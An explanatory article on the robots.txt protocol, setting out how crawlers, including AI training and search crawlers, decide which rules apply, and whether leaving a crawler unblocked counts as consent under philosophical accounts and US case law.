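# Robots.txt as consent to web crawling, and what happens when a crawler's purpose changes

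## What robots.txt is and what it was made for

Robots.txt is a plain text file in which the owner of a website asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. It sits at a fixed address at the top of the site, such as www.example.com/robots.txt, so that a visiting program can find it with a single request before fetching anything else. Its formal name is the Robots Exclusion Protocol. A file that asks every such program to keep out of one folder needs only two lines:

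```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The asterisk stands for any crawler, and the path after "Disallow" is the part of the site that crawlers should skip. An owner can also address a specific crawler by name, and fixed matching rules determine which lines apply to each one.

Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) put the number of websites relying on robots.txt at about half a billion. Some years later, in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Illyes counted more than 4 billion hosts in Google's records. The two figures measure different things, since a host is a single server name, and shop.example.com and www.example.com each need their own file.

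For most of its history, robots.txt mattered mainly to search engines. That changed in 2023, when AI companies began to publish the names of crawlers that site owners could disallow in the file. OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, on 7 August 2023. A year later, 35.7% of the world's 1,000 largest websites were blocking it, according to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026).

### What can happen to one web page

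Suppose a small bakery has a page on its website about keeping a sourdough starter alive.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links. There is no central registry of web pages, so the crawler has to discover them. Google's guide to Search explains that its crawler, Googlebot, finds many new pages through links on pages it has already visited. If a baking forum links to the sourdough page, Googlebot can find the address there, request the page from the bakery's server and keep a copy. Martijn Koster, the engineer who proposed robots.txt, complained in *Robots in the Web* (1995) that the old nicknames "spider" and "wanderer" are misleading, because a robot (the usual word for a crawler in the 1990s) does not move anywhere. It is one piece of software that retrieves documents from remote sites.

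Each request normally carries a User-Agent header, a line that names the visiting program. The crawler's developer chooses the text. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the current standard, gives a made-up example: "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ExampleBot/0.1; https://www.example.com/bot.html)". The short name, ExampleBot, is the product token, which the bakery would write in its robots.txt file to address this crawler. The standard recommends that the header also describe the crawler's purpose, which the example does by linking to an explanatory page.

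The next step is search indexing, in which Google's software analyses the sourdough page's words, title and images, groups the page with any near-duplicates elsewhere on the web, and may store the result in a very large database called the index. When somebody searches for "sourdough starter smells of vinegar", Google looks for matches in the index and ranks them. The bakery's page appears as a link, and anyone who clicks it goes to the bakery's website.

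In AI training, the copied text instead joins an enormous collection that a training program uses to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Afterwards, the page remains in the model mainly as a slight influence on those numbers. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) notes that models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. But a person who asks a trained model about a vinegary starter gets a newly composed answer, which need not link to the bakery.

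Grounding uses the page after training is over. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), sent to a House of Lords committee, describes it as connecting a model's output to sources of information, which can reduce the chance of false output. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the sourdough page, or a stored copy, and passes the text to the trained model along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. The answer may cite the bakery, and the reader may click through to its site.

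The bakery's server log shows little of this. It records that a program asked for a page and received it. OpenAI uses separate names for its training crawler and its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, so that a site owner can admit one and refuse the other. If the owner admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes to avoid fetching everything twice.

### Koster's proposal

In 1993 there were few robots, and the trouble they caused was mostly technical. Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, first tried appealing to the programmers. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked them to consider whether they needed a robot at all, given the strain on networks and machines, and suggested that they might use data another robot had already collected. To somebody worried about load, sharing data was good manners because it saved a second crawl, though passing crawled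 pages to a third party is one of the things site owners object to in the AI era.

Robots put a real strain on web servers. Koster once simulated 20 simultaneous retrievals from his own server, which slowed almost to a stop within minutes. In April 1995, the same week he wrote about this test, a robot crashed his server with 170 requests in a row.

On 25 February 1994 Koster (1994), in *Important*, proposed a standard that would let the maintainers of a server indicate whether they wanted robots and, if so, where. He sent the proposal to www-talk, a mailing list for people building the web. He called it a "partial solution", stressed that it required no changes to servers, browsers or protocols, and asked the list not to start arguing about whether robots were good or bad. He said the major robot writers were in favour. On 30 June a separate mailing list for robot authors reached a consensus.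 Three days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, reported that most of the robots in operation either already followed the standard or had authors who had promised they soon would.

The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), the agreed text, gives the reasons for robots.txt. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had entered parts of sites that were unsuitable for them, such as endless trees of automatically generated pages, temporary files, and scripts that performed an action when opened, like registering a vote. Its sample file excludes one folder because it is "an infinite virtual URL space" and another because its contents will soon disappear. None of these reasons concerns what a robot's owner does with the pages afterwards.

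Two features of the 1994 text have lasted. The protocol was "not enforced by anybody", and if a site had no robots.txt file, or an empty one, all robots would "consider themselves welcome". That default was sensible for a protocol meant to keep a few badly behaved programs out of unsuitable parts of websites, since hardly any site owner had yet heard of the file.

A robot's purpose was part of the ethical discussion at the time, but robots.txt had no way to express it. Koster (1995) asked whether the burden a robot places on others is justified, and he thought the answer could depend on who benefited. A robot whose data went back to the community might be acceptable where one serving a single user was not. A site owner who wanted to apply this distinction had to find out which robots were which and list them by name.

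### From convention to standard

For 25 years robots.txt had no official status. In Koster's 1995 account, compliance was voluntary and depended on public pressure, helped by how easy the standard was to implement. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, argued that a recognised standards body should back any future version. For a long time none did, and programmers filled the gaps in the 1994 text in different ways.

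On 1 July 2019 Google announced that it had worked with Koster, webmasters and other search engines to document how the protocol worked in practice, and had submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF published it in September 2022 as RFC (Request for Comments) 9309. Koster and three Google employees wrote it. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of two levels on the IETF's standards track, and many widely used protocols remain at that level.

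RFC 9309 was published about two months before ChatGPT appeared. It left the 1994 rules in place and mostly settled practical matters, such as what a crawler should do when the file fails to load and how long it may rely on an old copy. Google had described the draft in terms of search, saying it would let publishers decide what crawlers could fetch and what might be "potentially shown to interested users".

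### A request and a refusal

The introduction to RFC 9309 describes robots.txt rules as ones "that crawlers are requested to honor" and adds, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." RFC 9309 later states that a crawler that has downloaded the file "MUST follow the parseable rules". In IETF documents, however, a capitalised MUST is a condition for conforming to the standard. A program that ignores the file fails to conform but can still retrieve the page.

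Suppose the bakery disallows its sourdough page in robots.txt and a crawler requests the page anyway. To the server, robots.txt is just another file to send on request. It doesn't check the file before responding, so it sends the sourdough page as it would to any visitor. The rule works only if the crawler reads the file and obeys it.

Unlike robots.txt, a login makes the server withhold a page until the visitor supplies valid credentials. A program without them receives an error message. Koster and colleagues recommend this kind of measure to owners who need real control, and name HTTP Authentication, the web's built-in password mechanism. They also warn that listing a folder in robots.txt reveals that it exists, because anyone can read the file.

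A server can reject particular visitors by checking the User-Agent header and answering unwelcome names with the status code 403 ("forbidden") instead of the page. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this method for blocking programs that fetch a page when a user asks a chatbot something, since most of them ignore robots.txt. Unlike robots.txt, this is a technical block, but it is weaker than a login because a program can send a false name. Firewalls can also reject traffic by network address.

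Illyes, who co-wrote the standard, accepts this limitation. He wrote in a paper for a 2024 workshop on AI and crawling that the protocol runs on an "honor system" and will never authorise access. He described it as a control for well-behaved crawlers and said that for the others "we will always have firewalls".

### Copies in exchange for visitors

Robots.txt has lasted three decades as an honour system, even though one side is made up of large companies. Hardie (2024) gives two reasons in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*. First, if a crawler ignored the file, site owners could block its addresses, send it junk data, or in some cases turn to a regulator. Second, each side wanted the other to do well, because search engines needed pages to list and sites wanted the traffic.

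The second reason was probably the more important. An early O'Reilly book on web servers already took it for granted, asking how else sites would "be listed by search engines and attract potential customers". Thirty years later, in *The text file that runs the internet* (Pierce, 2024), Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the publishing platform Medium, described the same trade. Google downloads all of Medium's pages, "and in exchange we get a significant amount of traffic." Medium gave up some bandwidth and a copy of its site. Google had good reason to respect robots.txt, because a search engine that antagonised site owners risked losing the pages it depended on.

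Pierce calls this exchange a handshake deal, which is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean a contract. Robots.txt has no term promising visitors in return for crawling, and Google tells site owners that it does not guarantee to crawl, index or show any page. The exchange lasted because it suited both sides. An owner who disliked it could disallow Googlebot, but the site would then disappear from much of Google's results.

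AI training offers the site no comparable return. Hardie argues that a search engine brings attention to the content it has copied, whereas a generative model produces new text and may replace the work it learned from. Stubblebine said that Medium was getting "literally zero" from AI companies, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Pierce that OpenAI's part in the arrangement included respecting robots.txt and keeping ChatGPT free for most users. Free access benefits the public at large, and the bakery gets the same share of that benefit whether or not its page was in the training data. Grounding falls somewhere in between, since a grounded answer can link to its source, though fewer readers may follow that link than would click on a search result.

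### Uses outside the exchange

In his 1996 evaluation of robots.txt, Koster distinguished between fetching a page and using it. He observed that owners disallowed some pages to stop robots from retrieving them and others only to keep them out of search indexes, and that the file did not distinguish between the two. He suggested a separate instruction, "DontIndex". Search engines came to support similar instructions, placed in individual pages, but these covered only search engines' own uses of a page.

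In 2017 the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages for posterity, announced that it would stop abiding by robots.txt. Mark Graham, who directs its Wayback Machine, wrote that files "geared toward search engine crawlers do not necessarily serve our archival purposes". On this view, an owner who had turned search engines away had expressed no opinion about archiving. The same reasoning seems to apply to permissions. A bakery that let Googlebot in around 2010, hoping that home bakers would find it, was deciding about search results and could hardly have had language models in mind.

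Google has described the protocol inconsistently. In his workshop paper, Illyes presented robots.txt, together with page-level instructions, as a way for owners to control how crawlers' operators use what they fetch, including for AI training. In October 2026, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had described the standard more narrowly in a new video, as covering crawling but not how anyone uses the content. Meanwhile, the IETF has been working on a separate vocabulary for preferences about use, and *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a draft of it. On the narrower reading, a robots.txt file that admits a crawler allows it to take a copy. It is unclear what, if anything, the owner has thereby agreed to when the copy is used to train a model and no visitors come back.

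## How a crawler works out which rules apply to it

What a robots.txt file permits depends on which crawler is reading it, and the result is sometimes the opposite of what the owner intended. In *RFC 9309*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues set out the procedure a crawler should follow. It works on groups. A group is one or more user-agent lines, each naming a crawler, together with the Allow and Disallow rules that come after them. A crawler that wants a page from the bakery's website goes through these steps:

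1. It downloads robots.txt from the host that holds the page.
2. It looks for groups that name its product token, ignoring the difference between capital and small letters.
3. If several groups name it, it merges their rules into one group.
4. If no group names it, it uses the wildcard group, which is headed "User-agent: *".
5. If there is no wildcard group either, no rules apply and it may fetch anything.
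6. If it has found a group, it compares the page's address with the rules there and obeys the most specific one that matches.

### Choosing a group

A crawler follows one set of rules, either its own or the wildcard group's. Suppose the bakery's file has an ExampleBot group that disallows /cakes/ and, further down, a second ExampleBot group that disallows /bread/. ExampleBot must stay out of both folders, but it ignores the wildcard group's rules. Google confirms both points in its guide to how its crawlers interpret the standard, and adds that the order of the groups makes no difference.

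User-agent lines with no rule between them share the rules that follow, even if another kind of line separates them. In Google's example, a file names crawler "a", gives the address of a sitemap (a list of the site's pages), then names crawler "b" and disallows everything. Both crawlers have to stay out, although the owner might have thought the rule applied only to "b".

If a crawler's name appears at the end of the file with no rules after it, Koster and colleagues treat it as an empty group, which lets that crawler fetch everything. An owner who deletes the last Disallow line under that name but leaves the name therefore opens the whole site to the crawler, even if the wildcard group disallows every page.

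The crawler's name must also be spelt correctly, though case doesn't matter, so "gptbot" matches GPTBot but "GPT-Bot" does not. If the file contains only the misspelt name, GPTBot follows the wildcard group, or may fetch the whole site if there isn't one. Crawlers should also ignore any rule that comes before the first user-agent line, so a file consisting only of "Disallow: /" doesn't block any crawler.

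A site owner cannot combine the asterisk in "User-agent: *" with letters to match a set of crawler names. For example, "User-agent: *Bot" does not cover all crawlers whose names end in "Bot", because a product token may contain only letters, underscores and hyphens. Google ignores the asterisk in "googlebot*" and reads the line as "googlebot".

### Matching a path

Once the crawler has found its group, it compares each rule with the page's path, the part of the address that starts at the first slash after the host name. A plain rule matches if the path starts with the same text. "Disallow: /private" therefore covers /private-parties.html as well as everything in the /private/ folder, while "Disallow: /private/" covers only the folder. Matching is normally case-sensitive, so neither rule covers /Private/.

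If more than one rule matches, the crawler must use the one with the most octets (units of eight bits). An ordinary letter, digit or slash takes up one octet, so for most English-language addresses this is the rule with the most characters. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule tie, the crawler should follow the Allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

The order in which the owner wrote the rules does not matter. The Russian search company Yandex uses much the same method. Yandex's *Disallow and Allow directives* explains that the company's crawler sorts the rules from shortest to longest and uses the last one that matches.

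In a path, unlike in a user-agent line, an asterisk stands for any run of characters, including none. A dollar sign marks the end of the address. "Disallow: /*.pdf$" covers /menu.pdf but not /menu.pdf?version=2, because the second address continues after "pdf". An owner who writes "Allow: /$" next to "Disallow: /" lets crawlers fetch the home page and nothing else. Both rules match the home page, but the Allow rule takes precedence because it is one character longer.

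Google counts wildcard symbols when it measures a rule's length. "Allow: /page" and "Disallow: /*.ph" both match /page.php5, and both paths are five octets long, so the Allow rule applies and Googlebot may fetch the page. An owner who relies on patterns to keep crawlers out may need to compare the lengths of conflicting rules.

A missing slash can reverse a rule. "Disallow: /" disallows every page on the site, but "Disallow:" with nothing after it disallows none. Google's *Useful robots.txt rules* lists the empty version as a way to allow every crawler, equivalent to having no robots.txt file.

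### How a named crawler escapes the wildcard group

Suppose the bakery keeps its wholesale prices in a folder called /private/ and old news in /archive/. The owner doesn't want OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to take the old news, except for the 2024 folder, which has a report on a baking competition that the bakery won. The file reads:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/

User-agent: GPTBot
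Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2024/
```

GPTBot finds a group with its own name and takes its rules from there. A crawler that the file does not name uses the wildcard group. If both follow the standard, they reach these results:

| Page | GPTBot | A crawler the file does not name |
|---|---|---|
| /private/prices.html | May fetch | Must not fetch |
| /archive/2023/report.html | Must not fetch | May fetch |
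| /archive/2024/report.html | May fetch | May fetch |

Both of GPTBot's rules match /archive/2024/report.html. The Allow rule applies because its path, "/archive/2024/" (14 octets), is longer than the Disallow rule's path, "/archive/" (9 octets). Only the Disallow rule matches the 2023 report, so GPTBot may not fetch that page.

The file lets GPTBot fetch the price list, because GPTBot's group has no rule about /private/ and a crawler may fetch any page that no rule matches. The owner wrote that group to place extra limits on GPTBot, but naming the crawler exempted it from the only rule that covered the price list. OpenAI treats a Disallow rule for GPTBot as a sign that the content should not be used for training, but this file has no such rule for the price list.

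To fix the file, the owner can repeat "Disallow: /private/" in the GPTBot group and in the group for every other crawler the file names. The owner would also need to copy any rule later added to the wildcard group into each of these groups for it to apply there, so a site with separate groups for a dozen AI crawlers has a dozen places to update.

In July 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Why It May Ignore Robots.txt And Negatively Impact SEO* described an example of this mistake, raised on Reddit by somebody working on a client's online shop. Spammers had typed advertisements into the shop's search box, which generated pages containing the ads, and Google had indexed those pages even though robots.txt disallowed /search. John Mueller of Google found a file that seemed to belong to the shop. It had a group for Googlebot and a longer wildcard group, and Googlebot was following only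 its own group. Mueller advised copying the wildcard rules into the Googlebot group, or listing all the crawlers that should share a set of rules at the top of one group.

Even a correctly placed rule might not have kept the spam out of search results. Google can list the address of a page it has never fetched, though without an extract of its text. An owner who wants to keep a page out of results altogether has to put a "noindex" tag in the page and allow the crawler to fetch it. Yandex's *Using robots.txt* likewise warns that the crawler cannot discover the tag if the owner also disallows the page.

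Keeping the groups separate lets an owner make an exception for one crawler without rewriting the rules for the rest. One of Google's sample files disallows a folder of scripts and style sheets for all other crawlers but allows Googlebot to crawl it, because Googlebot needs those files to render the pages as a visitor would see them. This is convenient for giving a crawler more access, but an owner who wants to give it less has to remember to copy the general rules into its group.

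### When the crawler cannot read the file

If a crawler requests robots.txt and doesn't receive it, what it may fetch depends on the three-digit status code the server returns. Codes from 400 to 499, such as 404 ("not found"), mean that the file is unavailable, and RFC 9309 then allows the crawler to fetch anything on the server.

For a site that never had a robots.txt file, this is the 1994 default. But it also applies when the file exists and the server withholds it. If the bakery's security software answers requests for robots.txt with the refusal code 403 but still lets crawlers fetch other pages, the file's Disallow rules have no effect. Google (2023) warned about this after some sites used such codes to slow Googlebot down. Google's one exception is code 429 ("too many requests"), which it treats as a server error. RFC 9309 has no such exception.

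Each host needs its own robots.txt, so a crawler may also be looking for a different file from the one the owner edited. If the bakery stores its photographs at images.example.com and that host has no robots.txt, the rules at www.example.com do not cover them. The http and https versions of a host also need separate files, according to Google's *robots.txt report*. When a server redirects the request for robots.txt, crawlers should follow at least five redirects in a row. If they still haven't reached the file, they may treat it as unavailable, which again leaves the site open to crawling.

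Server errors have the opposite result. If the server returns a code from 500 to 599, or the network fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. Illyes, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *500/503 HTTP Status Code On Robots.txt Can Remove Your Site From Google*, explained that when Google can't tell what the file contains, crawling as if everything were open would do more harm than staying away. This can hurt sites that want visitors, because a long failure of robots.txt can remove a site from Google's results even if all its pages work.

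An owner cannot rely on an error to keep crawlers out indefinitely, though. After a "reasonably long period", for which Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days, a crawler may treat the file as unavailable and fetch any page, or keep using an old copy. Google stops crawling for the first 12 hours and then uses the last good version for the next 30 days. If the bakery wrote a stricter file just before its server broke down, and Google had not yet fetched it, Google would follow the old, more permissive version during those 30 days.

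A crawler may also receive a file it can't fully use. Google skips any lines it can't parse and obeys the rest. When the file is missing, some servers send an ordinary web page with a success code instead. Google searches that page for rules, and if it finds none, nothing restricts the crawler. An owner who checks only that the address loads might not notice that the file is missing.

#### Old copies and long files

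A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt instead of downloading the file before every page, but it should not use the copy for more than 24 hours unless the file has become unreachable. A new refusal can therefore take a day to have an effect, and a crawler that fetches pages in the meantime under its saved copy is following the standard. OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a change, and Meta asks owners to allow up to 24 hours. Google's crawlers may share a saved copy with one another.

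The delay also makes robots.txt unreliable for blocking a crawler at set times of day. A site's technician wanted to block Googlebot each morning and readmit it each afternoon to reduce the load on a busy server. In an answer reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, Mueller called this a bad idea, because Google might not see the change until the next day, and recommended returning a 503 or 429 status code at busy times instead.

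The length of a robots.txt file affects which rules apply only when the file is very large. A crawler must be able to read at least 500 kibibytes (512,000 bytes), enough for some 25,000 lines of 20 characters each. Google ignores any rules past that point. If the file is larger than 500 KB, Yandex considers the entire site open for indexing, including the parts that the owner disallowed in the first few lines.

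Yandex does the same if the server does not return code 200 (success), either directly or after a redirect. Read literally, this includes server errors, for which RFC 9309 requires the crawler to stay out. Amazon's crawlers also behave as if the file did not exist whenever they cannot fetch it, according to documentation last updated on 26 October 2026. They may therefore continue crawling during an outage that makes Googlebot stop.

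Amazon also allows its crawlers to use a copy of robots.txt that is up to 30 days old, although it says on the same page that changes may take about 24 hours to apply. A site owner who has just refused Amazonbot, which may collect pages for training Amazon's AI models, cannot tell from that page when the refusal will take effect.

### Crawlers with rules of their own

Some crawlers ignore the wildcard group. Google lists three in current use: AdsBot-Google and AdsBot-Google-Mobile, which check the quality of pages that advertisements lead to, and Mediapartners-Google, which visits sites that carry Google's advertising. A site owner who disallows everything under "User-agent: *" has not refused these crawlers and has to name each one to do so. Google justifies this by saying that the crawlers serve products for which the site and Google already have an agreement.

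Other Google programs ignore robots.txt entirely. Google-Safety looks for malware behind links people post on Google's services, and GoogleDocs fetches data for spreadsheet formulas. Google says its ordinary crawlers, including Googlebot, "always respect robots.txt rules for automatic crawls".

Yandex lets a site owner address most of its crawlers at once with the name "Yandex", and a group with that name cancels the wildcard group for them. But Yandex's *The User-agent directive* notes that some Yandex robots may ignore even the "Yandex" group, and that an owner must use their exact names to give them instructions.

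Apple's crawler, Applebot, sometimes follows rules written for a competitor. If a file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot, Apple says that Applebot will follow Googlebot's instructions. An advisory published as Packet Storm's *Applebot* shows what this can do, using a file that admits Google and is meant to refuse everyone else:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow:

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

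Under RFC 9309, Applebot falls in the wildcard group and must stay out, but Apple's rule lets it follow Googlebot's group and fetch the whole site. Apple may also use the pages Applebot collects to train its AI models, unless the site disallows a separate token, Applebot-Extended. Sites that block all crawlers by default and make exceptions for a few are the most exposed to this problem. The owner can prevent it by adding a group that names Applebot and disallows everything.

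Amazon has a similar policy for Amzn-SearchBot, which gathers pages for search in products such as Alexa. If a robots.txt file doesn't mention Amzn-SearchBot but allows other search crawlers, Amzn-SearchBot follows the rules for those crawlers. Amazon does not explain which rules it would choose if the file allowed Googlebot into one folder and Microsoft's Bingbot into another. Amazon says Amzn-SearchBot does not collect pages for training generative AI.

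Apple's documentation also departs from RFC 9309, this time in the site owner's favour. Its sample file has an Applebot group that disallows /private/ and a wildcard group that disallows /not-allowed/. Apple says Applebot will avoid both folders. A crawler following RFC 9309 would avoid only /private/, because a crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group. If Apple's example is accurate, the mistake in the bakery's file would do no harm with Applebot, but an owner who learned the format from Apple's page would write files that give other crawlers more access than the owner intended.

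Operators differ on whether robots.txt applies to programs that fetch a page at a user's request. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, and Meta says that Meta-ExternalFetcher may bypass them, in both cases because a person started the request. Amazon says that Amzn-User might not follow every rule. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes a similar position on its fetcher, whereas Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. If the bakery disallowed all of these programs in identical terms, some of them might still retrieve the sourdough page.

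Operators also differ in which non-standard lines they support. The most familiar is "Crawl-delay", which sets how long a crawler should wait between requests. Anthropic supports it, but Apple and Amazon do not. RFC 9309 permits crawlers to interpret extra lines as long as these don't interfere with the standard ones. The newer proposals for rules about how content may be used rely on this permission. A crawler that doesn't recognise an extra line can skip it.

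A site owner can test a robots.txt file with the open-source parser that Google uses in Search. But the parser applies Google's interpretation of the standard, so it would report that the advisory's sample file blocks Applebot, even though, according to Apple, Applebot is allowed to crawl the site.

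## Whether leaving a crawler unblocked counts as consent

A crawler that finds no rule against a page may fetch it and still conform to the standard. Search companies and a news-clipping service have argued in court for something stronger, namely that a site which leaves crawlers unblocked has given them permission. In steps, the argument is:

1. The site could have refused the crawler.
2. Refusing is cheap, and site owners know how to do it.
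3. The site did not refuse.
4. Therefore the site agreed.

The premises are roughly true of a newspaper with a web team but much less certain of the bakery. Even when they are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise about when silence counts as agreement.

### Whether the site could easily have refused

An owner can refuse a crawler by name only after learning its name. Nobody outside OpenAI could have written a rule for GPTBot before the company announced it in August 2023. Disallowing everything in the wildcard group would have covered crawlers that were still unknown, but it would also have excluded every search engine the owner had not named.

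Writing one robots.txt rule takes almost no effort, but maintaining a list of crawlers to block takes more. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compiled 63 names of AI-related crawlers and fetchers. Reputable news sites mentioned 15.5 of them on average, and the most restrictive site disallowed 54. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged this burden and promised to support a shared robots.txt line that refuses AI training by every participating company. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic made similar promises, and all four companies have committed to supporting the line by 2027, according to Cooper (2026) in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Once the shared line works, an owner's failure to object will be better evidence of agreement than it is now, provided the owner knows about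 the line.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 23% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after the GPTBot announcement. By May 2025 the share was nearly 60%. Some of the sites that added blocks in those 20 months may have consented at first and then changed their minds, but it seems likelier that many had not yet considered the question in 2023. Among misinformation sites with a robots.txt file, only 9.1% disallowed any AI crawler. The other owners may want their claims in training data or may never have looked at the file, and the file would look the same in either case.

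A site that leaves a crawler unblocked in robots.txt may have refused it elsewhere. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) summarises an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains whose text went into AI training collections. Restrictions in the sites' terms of service covered 45% of C4, one of the largest of these collections, and often contradicted the sites' robots.txt files. Some owners also try to refuse in robots.txt and fail, like the owner whose separate group for GPTBot accidentally gave it access to the price list.

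### When silence amounts to agreement

People sometimes consent by saying nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* distinguishes express consent, given in words or by an act such as raising a hand, from tacit consent, which can be given through silence or inaction. The philosopher A. John Simmons examined tacit consent in a 1976 essay on political obligation. In his example, as Edward retells it, board members hear that their next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday. They are asked for objections, and by staying silent they agree to the new time.

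Simmons thought that silence had this effect only under certain conditions. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent, Individual Will and Political Obligation* quotes his list, which comes to this:

- The situation makes it perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person is aware of this.
- There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
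- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

A missing rule in robots.txt has little in common with the silence of Simmons's board members, because nobody asks a bakery whether it objects to having its website crawled. OpenAI publishes instructions for blocking GPTBot, but only an owner who has heard of GPTBot would look for them. Owners also have no set deadline for objecting. The crawler may come on any day, and nobody tells them when a copy is about to be used in training. Once it has been used, an objection comes too late for that model. The argument for consent relies most on how easy it is to refuse, but easy refusal meets only one of Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent.

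Joseph Raz, another philosopher, put more weight on what the silent person has in mind. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes his definition, under which an action or omission is consent only if the person believes that it will change someone else's rights or duties. Raz also required the person to expect observers to understand it that way. He gave the example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Most visitors go in to enjoy themselves and don't think about taking on an obligation. Similarly, a website owner who has never written a robots.txt file usually has no belief about what its absence allows OpenAI to do. An owner without that belief has not consented under Raz's definition, however easy it was to refuse.

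A crawler's operator can't know what a site's owner was thinking and has to go by outward signs, so it may be too strict to require that the owner actually meant to give permission. Even so, a missing robots.txt rule is weak evidence of consent, because so many owners have never thought about AI crawlers.

### Testing a permissive file

Philosophers and privacy scholars commonly say that a person consenting to a use should know what the use is, agree to something specific, be free to refuse without penalty, have the authority to agree, and be able to withdraw consent later.

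An owner whose robots.txt file names GPTBot and allows it to crawl everything has probably agreed to a known use by a known company, because OpenAI has published what GPTBot is for. Chowdhury reports that GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites both allow and disallow by name most often.

A wildcard group with an empty Disallow line is much vaguer. It admits every crawler, whatever its purpose, including ones that do not exist yet. People can knowingly give permission that broad, as photographers do when they release pictures for any use. But an owner who only wanted to appear in search results would write the same two lines.

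Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, doubts that more careful choices would solve this kind of problem. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that privacy rules based on notice and consent wrongly assume that people can understand all the relevant facts when they choose. Nissenbaum's alternative, contextual integrity, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, calls it a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. In passages from an earlier book, *Privacy in Context* (2009), that Internet2 reproduces, Nissenbaum treats people's entrenched expectations as a record of existing norms and recommends comparing established and new practices by how well each serves the relevant values.

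Site owners on the open web customarily let crawlers copy their pages in return for visitors. AI training uses the same copies for another purpose and sends few visitors back, so on Nissenbaum's approach it needs a justification beyond the absence of a Disallow line. It might have one if widely useful models serve the public better than the old arrangement did. However, Nissenbaum developed the approach for personal information, and it suits posts about somebody's health or family better than advice on sourdough.

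Whether a site owner is free to refuse depends on the crawler. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* describes Simmons's example of an unacceptable penalty, a board whose members must cut off an arm to object. Disallowing GPTBot does not affect a site's Google results. Where one crawler collects pages for both search and AI, a site that blocks it can lose much of its audience, so leaving it unblocked is poor evidence that the owner accepts the AI uses.

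*Managing exposure of Web content to AI systems* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2024), a position paper by a staff member at the web standards body W3C, gives two reasons why consent is harder to withdraw from AI training than from search. A search company usually keeps its crawl data private and under its own control, and regularly removes material from it. AI developers often train on public collections, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them. Removing one site's content from a finished model is also close to impossible. If the bakery disallows GPTBot tomorrow, that will prevent future visits but won't change existing models.

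Consent can be valid even when it is irreversible, as with consent to an operation, but surgeons ask for it explicitly and in advance because the patient cannot undo the result. Hazaël-Massieux similarly argues that an opt-out protocol is a poor fit for a use of web content that site owners cannot reverse.

### What US courts have inferred

In US law, a copyright owner can license a use without putting anything in writing, if the owner's conduct allows the other side to infer consent. Courts call this an implied licence. (European copyright law starts from a different question, whether the owner has reserved the work against automated copying.)

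The leading case for inferring consent from a website's settings is *Field v. Google Inc* (2006), from the federal district court in Nevada. Blake Field, a writer and lawyer, produced 51 works in three days in January 2004 and published them on his own website. He wrote a robots.txt file that allowed all robots, because he wanted search engines to list the site. He knew that Google's results included "Cached" links to its stored copies of pages, and that he could prevent these links by adding a "no-archive" tag to his pages. He left the tag out, and when the links appeared he sued Google for $2.55 million. The court concluded that he had set out to manufacture a claim.

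In Field v. Google, the court held that Field's conduct was "reasonably interpreted as the grant of a license to Google for that use", meaning the "Cached" link. The court inferred the licence from the absence of a no-archive tag, which specifically controlled that link, and not from the permissive robots.txt file. Field had not complained about the copy Googlebot made when it first visited, so the court did not have to decide whether the file licensed even that copy. Google also won on several other grounds, including fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

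Two years later, a federal court in Pennsylvania went a little further. A writer named Parker sued Yahoo and Microsoft for storing and displaying copies of his work, but admitted that he had deliberately chosen not to use robots.txt. According to Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines, Part II* (2008), the court treated this admission as conclusive on the question of an implied licence. Out-Law News quotes the judge as saying that silence may be equivalent to a licence, "especially where the plaintiff knows of the defendant's use and encourages it". Proskauer's summary describes Field as another author without a robots.txt file, although the Nevada court found that he had written one to let robots in.

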